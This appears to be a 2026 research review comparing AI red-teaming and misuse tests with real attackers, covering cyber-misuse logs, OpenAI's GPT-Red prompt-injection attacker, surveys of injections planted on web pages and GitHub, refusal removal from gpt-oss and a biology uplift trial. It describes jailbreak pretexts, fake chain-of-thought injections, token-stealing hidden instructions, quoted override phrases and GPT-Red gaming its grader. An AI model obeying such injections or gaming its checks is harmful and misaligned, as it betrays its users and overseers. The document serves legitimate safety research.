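| Getting past refusals | Ciphers, role-play, optimised text, universal jailbreaks | Claims of ownership or permission, contest and bug-bounty pretexts (Cisco Talos, Google) |
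| Form of the request | A set list of openly harmful questions or tasks | Long coding sessions, with work split across sessions, files and agents (Cisco Talos) |
| Interface | Often a chat window | Claude Code in 80% of cases (Guru and colleagues) |
| Accounts | An approved account, usually safe from bans | Stolen keys, fake accounts, resold access (Anthropic, Google Threat Intelligence Group) |
| Response to a refusal | Try the same model again | Try again, or switch to a less restricted model (Cisco Talos, Anthropic) |
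| Automation | One task at a time | Sometimes whole campaigns run by linked agents (Anthropic) |

Professional testers write better jailbreaks than most of the attackers in the logs, but they have fewer accounts and models to choose from. In a worst-case test, their greater skill with prompts can't make up for this weaker access.

Tests of a model's underlying ability can instead overstate what real attackers can do. UK AISI turns off developers' cyber classifiers for such tests and gives models internet access, to reflect what a capable attacker could do. The results show what an attacker could do with the model if its safeguards failed. An attacker who moves to an uncensored model also escapes the classifiers, but usually gets a weaker model.

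Some people do both criminal hacking and legitimate security work. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that hunted for unknown software flaws were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Hired testers and real attackers may therefore differ little in skills like finding software flaws.

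### Who is missing from the records

All of these sources miss attackers whom no company noticed and who left no files exposed. For example, suppose there are 80 unskilled attackers, each with a 50% chance of leaving a usable record, and 20 skilled ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, the records will contain 40 unskilled attackers and one skilled one, so skilled attackers make up 20% of all attackers but only about 2% of those recorded. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the records contain no skilled attackers, so researchers could easily find no elaborate jailbreaks even if every skilled attacker used one.

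This problem is clearest in Talos's logs, which came from people who had made security mistakes. Outsiders often discover AI-run attacks through such mistakes. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) describes an agent mapping the ministry's network by itself, which was discovered because someone had left directories open on a server the attackers used. A more careful operator could have run the same attack without anyone learning how it was done.

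The companies' own records have a different bias, toward misuse that is easier to detect. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, which are more likely to pick up an open request for malware than a series of neutrally worded tasks. This may partly explain the high share of malware development. A jailbreak that completely evades a classifier is especially likely to be missing, so a company can't infer from its list of bans that nobody uses one.

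Anthropic's September report instead over-represents skilled attackers, because the company chose its most notable and novel cases, which it warns "aren't typical misuse". The evidence therefore includes state-backed groups, but only those that used a commercial model and got caught. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no log with any AI company.

Talos found attackers who had left files in the open, while Google and Anthropic found attackers their classifiers had flagged. Both sets of evidence include simple pretexts and borrowed or stolen accounts, and this agreement is more believable because the evidence was collected in such different ways. But neither set covers attackers who left no files exposed and avoided being flagged.

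Another problem, which better data collection would not solve, is that attackers' behavior depends on the safeguards they face. Someone who can get malware by claiming to own a server has no reason to spend weeks on an automated jailbreak. Simple prompts in the logs may therefore reflect weak safeguards more than limited skill. Where safeguards are much stronger, as with Anthropic's classifiers for weapons, the attackers who remain may be more skilled and persistent than those in Talos's logs.

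Attackers' records are more useful for deciding what a test should include than what it can leave out. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that attackers use stolen keys, but the absence of ciphers from the logs doesn't mean testers can stop trying them.

### Scale AI's cyber tests

Some Scale AI researchers had called for tests that follow real attackers, and in November 2026 the company described its own approach to testing for cyber misuse. Oathout and colleagues test models as coding agents that write and run code, which is how attackers use them, and have security experts judge whether the result is dangerous. Their scoring rules account for two habits that also appear in Talos's logs. Attackers split up jobs, so graders score the whole conversation and count three partial answers that add up to a working tool as the tool. They also invent cover stories, so graders score a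 request on what the user is actually requesting.

Graders give each conversation two scores. The first measures how harmful the request was. Graders assign it before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer makes the same request look more malicious. The second measures how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, which graders judge by what the user would still have to supply. Together, the scores determine how serious a failure is. For example, providing a working vulnerability scanner is a medium failure if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

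Under these rules, the denial-of-service operator's conversation would count as a failure because the model supplied a tool before refusing later requests. Hephaestus would be harder to catch because its operators divided the work among separate agents, and a grader who read any one conversation might find nothing wrong.

Scale AI's headline result comes from a simpler test, in which it sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model did so for fewer than 16%, and the best two for fewer than 1%.

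Each of these prompts was a single message, so the test left out task splitting, which the scoring rules were designed to catch. A rate below 1% is therefore compatible with Talos's finding that attackers often got what they wanted from commercial coding tools over longer sessions. Newer models may also be better at refusing. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, but the result supports its point that an attacker refused by one model can often turn to a more permissive one.

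A model could also score well by refusing everyone, and most people who ask for security help are defenders. Scale AI's graders therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To measure such refusals, Scale Labs used 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional red teams. Recovered logs could provide a similar set of real prompts from attackers, though they would still over-represent careless attackers.

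## OpenAI's automated attacker and prompt injection on the open web

An attacker can use prompt injection without an account with an AI company, by leaving instructions on a web page, in an email or in a code repository for somebody's AI agent to read. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write such instructions. Other researchers have searched the web and GitHub, a code-sharing site, for injections that people have actually planted. GPT-Red is far more skilled than most of the people behind those injections. It also practises thefts that are very rare on the web, though common among the few attacks on GitHub.

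### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of reinforcement learning called self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. It had already used a smaller-scale version of the idea on its browser agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

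Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or fixing code. The training program picks a place where an outsider could have put text, such as a search result, an email body or a downloaded file. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent send a secret key to an outside server. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text it may change. It can test drafts on the agent, see the results and revise them before submitting a final version. The program then checks that the attack follows the rules, inserts it, and lets the agent continue its task.

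The attacker earns a reward if the defender takes the action the attack was meant to cause, and nothing if the attack broke the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing the task. Training then adjusts both models.

In a separate experiment, even a model without special training did better when it could refine its attack over several queries than when it used the same number of queries for independent attempts.

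### What the attacker and defenders learn

Early in training, the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. The defenders learned to resist these, and the attacker's success rate dropped until it found a new kind of attack. Later attacks included the fake chain of thought, which imitates the notes a reasoning model writes to itself. In one example, GPT-Red planted a search result that contained realistic material, then reasoning about an invented policy in the defender's style, and finally a command that sent out private data. The defender treated the reasoning as its own and ran the command.

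When OpenAI used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a few tricks. A varied group of defenders gave it an incentive to look for weaknesses specific to each one. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always work on the others.

Some of the attacker's successes came from exploiting the automatic grader. In one exercise, the defender had been told not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common among their attackers. Nasr and colleagues had the same problem when they attacked the twelve published defences. Nasr is also one of GPT-Red's developers.

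OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model that July, and kept GPT-Red itself inside the company. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had helped train every production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement.

### Success against people's scores and newer models

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares the automated attacker GPT-Red with human red-teamers. The scenarios came from a public prompt-injection competition in late 2025 and differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

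Part of that gap comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues add that people might think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not. This test couldn't measure that ability because the competition's organisers chose the scenarios.

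GPT-Red had less success against each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards. In the competition scenarios, its average success rate per attempt against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. Fake chains of thought succeeded in 94.8% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 4.1% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's lowest failure rate, 0.05%, was on direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI found no loss in the model's general abilities.

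A 4% success rate per attempt is still useful to a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 56% chance of at least one success. But OpenAI ran this test without the extra protections it uses in real products, so the rate overstates what an attacker could achieve against those products.

### Trials on working agents

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. Andon Labs built the agent, which talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but it didn't have full knowledge of the underlying model or the software around it.

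GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack included false data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. According to OpenAI, the simulation closely mirrored the real system. A criminal would have had to build a similar simulation or practise on the live machine, where somebody might notice the attempts.

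In the second trial, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. It was given ten data-theft tasks that were not part of its training, and it could choose their order and apply what it learned on one to the next. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training did about as well on the easy tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on harder ones. Both trials support the claim that GPT-Red can attack unfamiliar systems, although OpenAI chose the systems and supplied the means to practise.

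### What kind of attacker GPT-Red represents

OpenAI wanted GPT-Red's attacks to succeed, to vary, and to stay within the rules of each scenario. It did not reward them for resembling criminals' attacks. The limit on GPT-Red's access makes the training realistic. GPT-Red may change one tool's output or a few unprotected files, but not the user's own instruction files.

Within those limits, OpenAI's automated attacker has advantages that most outsiders lack. It can query the exact model it is attacking, sometimes gets a full record of what that model did, and often gets the probability the model assigned to each word. These advantages make it closer to a worst-case attacker than a typical one.

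GPT-Red's training setup is not the worst case in every respect. The training program decides where the attack text goes, and the agent is certain to read it. A real attacker has to attract the agent to the page but can plant text in several places at once. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. A defence that stops GPT-Red may therefore not have faced the strongest version of those attacks.

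### Do the defences work on unfamiliar attacks?

Two models that train together can become good at beating each other and little else. The attacker finds a trick, the defender learns to resist it, and both their scores may improve while other weaknesses remain.

Researchers at Microsoft saw signs of this problem when they trained attackers alongside a small defending model (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*). On standard safety tests, the defender became competitive with defenders from earlier research, but the attacks grew less varied as training went on. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem. The researchers warn that the loss of variety may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks.

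OpenAI's main remedy is to train against many defenders. To test whether GPT-5.6's resistance carried over to new attacks and tasks, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, and the attacks in the first test were deliberately hard, but the results are much less reassuring than the 0.05% failure rate on direct injections.

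They also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, and none worked on GPT-5.6. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had succeeded in only 13% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, and Jain and colleagues found that attacks replayed on a different model usually fail.

GPT-5.6 resisted new attacks from OpenAI's own attacking models and old attacks from people. A harder test would give skilled people, or an attacking model from another company, time to develop new attacks against it. The current results show that its resistance extends to new tasks and stronger attacks by GPT-Red, but not that it extends to attackers that use different approaches.

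### What people plant on web pages

The largest web survey with a published count is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive, along with two indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table shows the aims of the injections, some of which had more than one.

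| Aim | Injections | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
| Replacing the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
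| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal your hidden instructions |

Many of these injections came from website owners who wanted to annoy, detect or keep out the programs that copy their pages, and most were not criminal. Their writers put little work into the wording, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. About 87% were invisible to human visitors, often because they were in technical headers that browsers don't display.

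Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its task, but that figure was almost inevitable because they searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. Their search would have missed an injection written like GPT-Red's fake reasoning, and it could also have missed sites that show an injection only to AI agents.

Google searched the same public archive, which holds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, and reached a similar judgement about the attackers' skill. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. They saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

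Security companies look specifically for malicious pages, and they have found more determined attackers. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes twelve cases. One scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The attackers hid text off the screen, encoded it, split it into pieces and repeated it in several languages. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal.

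The scam advertisement was unusually elaborate. About three quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data had just one injection. Across the data, 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards were social engineering, such as claiming special authority or calling the request a test.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes an attacker who also tried to attract agents to a website. The attacker made the site for a fake software package and filled it with search terms that a programmer's agent might use. In hidden text, the attacker told the agent that it needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and gave a payment link. Zscaler lists the shoe-selling site in Unit 42's report among sites connected to the same operator, so the two companies' cases are not entirely independent.

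A Zscaler director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because a payment of $1 to $5 is unlikely to set off a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit.

### What people plant on GitHub

Coding agents read bug reports and proposed changes that anyone can post, and some of these agents hold passwords or can run commands. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million such posts and comments, and the descriptions of two million popular projects. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents, rather than for known phrases, and then reviewed the remaining candidates by hand.

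A search of the posts and comments found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Two thirds were messages from projects to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. The project descriptions contained another four attacks.

These attacks were rare but much more targeted than most injections on the web. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal passwords or other secrets, and 24 addressed an agent that the project ran. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers could only have learned by reading the project's workflow files.

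One attacker posted an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project, with hidden text aimed at the agent that looks for duplicate reports. In that text, the attacker invented a "maintenance verification mode" and instructed the agent to copy its access token in a disguised form to a place where a later step might reveal it. Another attacker asked for a new command in a small game, with a secret bonus of a million points for the person making the request. That injection was in plain English and didn't tell the agent to ignore anything.

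Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled, harmless tests. They kept attacks that sent data to services popular with security researchers, because criminals can use those services too. Some of the 43 may therefore be the work of researchers.

### Whether the real injections worked

None of these surveys measures how often planted text has fooled agents in ordinary use. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an injection like the one in the scam advertisement fooled a working ad checker. The researchers instead copied real injections into their own tests.

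Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in at most 1.1% when they received it in other formats. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text trials. Some of the low rates are misleading because certain models failed to produce any answer when pages were long.

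Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the models carried out any attacks after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool with no spending limit, and four paid for the fake licence. Two of the four were Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are far below GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, but the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The lower rates also come from single, fixed attacks that the attackers could not adjust to the model under test. A low success rate may still be worthwhile for an attacker, because a web page costs little to maintain and many agents may read it.

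### Where GPT-Red and real attackers differ

How closely the simulated attacker's goals match those of real attackers depends on where the agent works. OpenAI's sample attacks include stealing cloud passwords, forwarding secret keys, giving false payment instructions and turning off two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026). Theft was also the most common goal on GitHub, but only 13 of Khodayari and colleagues' 15,387 web injections tried to steal data. GPT-Red is therefore a fairly realistic stand-in for someone attacking coding agents, but a poor guide to what a browsing agent will usually meet. Focusing on harmful attacks is still reasonable for a safety test, since a command to return random numbers does little harm.

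Some of the tactics are also alike. GPT-Red and the attacker in Zscaler's report both disguised the harmful action as a routine part of the job. GPT-Red told a coding agent that a check had failed because a setup step was missing, and that step would have downloaded a malicious program. The attacker in Zscaler's report presented the $3 payment as the way to fix an error. The false administrator in the vending-machine attack resembles the claims of authority that Unit 42 found.

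The simulated and real attacks differ more in how the text reaches the agent. GPT-Red practises on search results, emails and files, all of which real attackers can reach, but it never has to get an agent to find the text. Zscaler's attacker put much of the work into that step. In a second campaign, an attacker presented a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site as the official one. No model believed this when the researchers also supplied the real site, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake in a test without it. GPT-Red's usual goals are actions such as sending data or running code, so training against it may do less to protect an agent from a page with false information about who runs it.

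Emails are missing from the comparison because researchers can't search private inboxes as they can public pages. An injection sent to one company's email agent could be much more carefully written than anything in these surveys.

The greatest difference is in effort. GPT-Red revises each attack against its target, while many website owners seem to post an injection and leave it. Of the affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues could check in an archive, 66% had already contained an injection a year earlier. Neither they nor Unit 42 list fake chains of thought among the techniques. But the attackers who studied GitHub projects' workflow files already did by hand some of the preparation that GPT-Red automates, and a model like GPT-Red would let them do the rest with little effort.

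## OpenAI's worst-case training of its open-weight model

GPT-Red attacks a model by changing the text it reads. Someone who has a model's weights can change the model itself, so tests that only send it prompts reveal little about what that person could do. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its staff simulated a well-funded attacker by retraining the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered, on most tests.

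Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this method malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means training a finished model further. Other developers had tended to report how often the released version of an open-weight model refused unsafe requests, although attackers can train refusals away. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss, found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers rigorously tested such models with the safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models.

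### The assumed attacker

The attacker in OpenAI's threat model understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Leaving out attackers who can is reasonable, because they would gain little from OpenAI's weights.

The budget is generous enough that the attacker could spend about as much on retraining the larger of the two gpt-oss models as it cost to train. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much of such a budget their own retraining used.

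The staff also used resources that money alone wouldn't buy: the reinforcement learning software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, internal biology datasets, and the data behind the company's Deep Research tool.

### The retraining

OpenAI started from a near-final version of the larger model and first trained it to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought the refusal rate close to zero without making the model worse at a hard science test.

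For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had greatly improved earlier models' scores on biological risk tests. They added public and internal sets of biology questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

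The model practised hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using a browser and a terminal with standard hacking tools. The researchers blocked websites containing the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The retraining improved the model much more in biology than in hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help there. Browsing didn't help much either, as the retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures came from mistakes that had little to do with security knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on promising approaches.

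### How the retrained model scored

OpenAI used o3 as its main comparison because it had judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking it. They also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

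| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss and experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
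| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Clearly better |

The expert scores come from groups chosen in different ways, so they aren't equally hard to beat. On the practical questions, the experts' most common answers score 80%, while the 80th percentile of individual experts is 63%, which every model beat. The model card puts o3 ahead on that test, but the paper puts it one point behind.

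SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

On the professional hacking challenges, the retrained model came within three percentage points of o3 when each model had 12 attempts. Its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. Without hints, no model completed any of five exercises on simulated networks.

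Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many more challenges a patient attacker could solve through repeated attempts. They fitted the curve pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)), where pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts and *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a lower α means that repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. The curve suggests that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

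### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues added that the release would give attackers little beyond what they could already get from other open-weight models.

Their second argument depended on what other companies had released by then. SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then the best open-weight model, and found gpt-oss generally ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through OpenAI's testing, and the company's own comparisons showed them to be competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain any of these rivals, so the comparisons probably overstate how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

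Like Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, this kind of comparison can miss a large total increase in risk. For example, if six developers in turn each released a model that scored three points above the best existing one, each could call its contribution small, but together they would have added 18 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

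### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed an early draft and details of the training data to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added the training on faulty protocols and the test with unpublished ones, tried a stronger hacking set-up, and separated refusals from real failures in its results.

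OpenAI rejected three urgent requests. One was to let the model produce several answers to each question and choose the best, in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. Another was to stop using ProtocolQA in its risk thresholds, since the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a large gap. The third was to analyze how far open-weight models could help where closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the analysis would reveal little.

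METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had met five of METR's six urgent requests. The sixth was for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first described a "holistic process", then told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the retrained model came to those thresholds.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

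### Whether the result limits real attackers

In August 2025 few criminals could have matched the money, data and software that OpenAI's staff used, so the test probably overestimated what a typical criminal could then have done with gpt-oss. It is less reliable as an upper limit on what any attacker could do, because the researchers did not try everything and attackers can keep the weights indefinitely.

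Wallace and colleagues list several things they left out. Their hacking data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several agents. They also did not restore the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some reason to expect little benefit from restoring them, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had trained on about twice as much biology data.

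OpenAI's staff had o3 write the faulty protocols, but an attacker in 2026 could use a much stronger model to write or check training data. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat every expert human score on tests of biological knowledge run by the non-profit SecureBio. Companies that distil Claude already collect its answers on a huge scale. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences. This would let less expert attackers attempt work that once required specialists.

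These advances don't show how much further anyone could improve gpt-oss, since a model of its size may be unable to learn much more. Researchers could find out by repeating the 2025 experiment with current methods and data, but even a reassuring result would apply only to gpt-oss. *Cleave* (2026), which tested open-weight models with their guardrails removed, reports that stronger base models are better at exploiting software. Developers therefore can't rely on OpenAI's result when they release a stronger model.

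METR also points out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish its version. A criminal who could never have paid for that training could download the result. OpenAI's threat model left this case out, so METR did not assess it. For an open-weight model, an upper limit has to cover the most capable people who might share their work, including those with no harmful intent.

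### What users did with the weights

Users began removing the refusals almost immediately. PromptLayer's *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf* describes an uncensored copy of the smaller model dated August 7, 2025, two days after the release, and reports 52,000 downloads. Its creator built it from someone else's uncensored copy. Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, shows a count of 139,400 for another version.

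The people who made these copies used abliteration, a technique that takes little compute and suppresses refusals by altering a model's weights directly. It doesn't always work as well as OpenAI's retraining. On the Hugging Face page for *gpt-oss-120b-abliterated*, an altered copy of the larger model, the uploader reports that it refused 26 of 100 harmful prompts, down from all 100 before the change.

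These users did only the first part of what OpenAI's staff had simulated, since suppressing refusals doesn't give a model new knowledge of biology or hacking. Download counts are also weak evidence of intent, because people want uncensored models for many harmless reasons. Cisco's logs showed that some criminals do switch to uncensored models, but anyone who had trained gpt-oss for a weapons project would be unlikely to publish the result.

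An early report of misuse turned out to involve another simulated attacker. In late August 2025, the security company ESET announced what it called the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which used the smaller gpt-oss model to write malicious scripts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET had not seen it in real attacks. Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that New York University researchers had written it to show that such an attack was possible, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

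### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Open-weight releases would be much less risky if attackers couldn't train the safeguards away. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented a method for making safeguards harder to train away. They used it to restrict a model's knowledge about weapons and to protect its refusals, and described it as the first method to withstand their own rigorous red teaming.

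Later that year Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined claims of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the simulated attacker's settings could defeat safeguards that had been reported as durable. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Nasr, later helped break the twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

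Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that defences against harmful fine-tuning assume a model has to learn harmful behaviour through further training. But a model has usually picked up much of the harmful knowledge already, and an attacker may only have to draw it out. On three collections of harmful requests, simple, well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning raised success rates against the protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A simulated attacker with more resources would still have missed this weakness if it only retrained models.

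Some developers instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal. Filtering has resisted retraining better than safeguards added afterwards, but it can't stop a model from using dangerous information that an attacker puts in the prompt. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. GovAI considers such filtering a way to slow attackers rather than stop them, because they can retrain the model on the missing sequences if those are public. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, researchers from Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and elsewhere also found that harmful knowledge can persist in a filtered model's internal layers, where common techniques can recover it.

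## Volunteers standing in for makers of biological weapons

OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss tested how well a model could answer questions about biology, but not what a person could do with the answers in a laboratory. Testing that requires volunteers. Researchers can't recruit would-be terrorists or ask anyone to make a pathogen, so they have students or scientists do harmless work that requires similar skills. If this work is easier than making a pathogen, or the volunteers are less determined than a real attacker, the result can mislead even when the researchers run the test perfectly.

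### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in a biological field. Between June and August 2025, the volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

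The researchers randomly assigned 76 volunteers to a control group that could search the internet, watch YouTube and read forums, but couldn't post questions, send email or use AI. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well safeguards hold. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups.

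The five tasks together imitated the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Volunteers had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers chose unrelated, harmless materials for the different tasks, so nobody practised a complete dangerous procedure.

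Volunteers got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick materials from a list that included things they didn't need, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed cell culture, cloning and virus production. Five people in the control group and four in the AI group did so. The table's success rates for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

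| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
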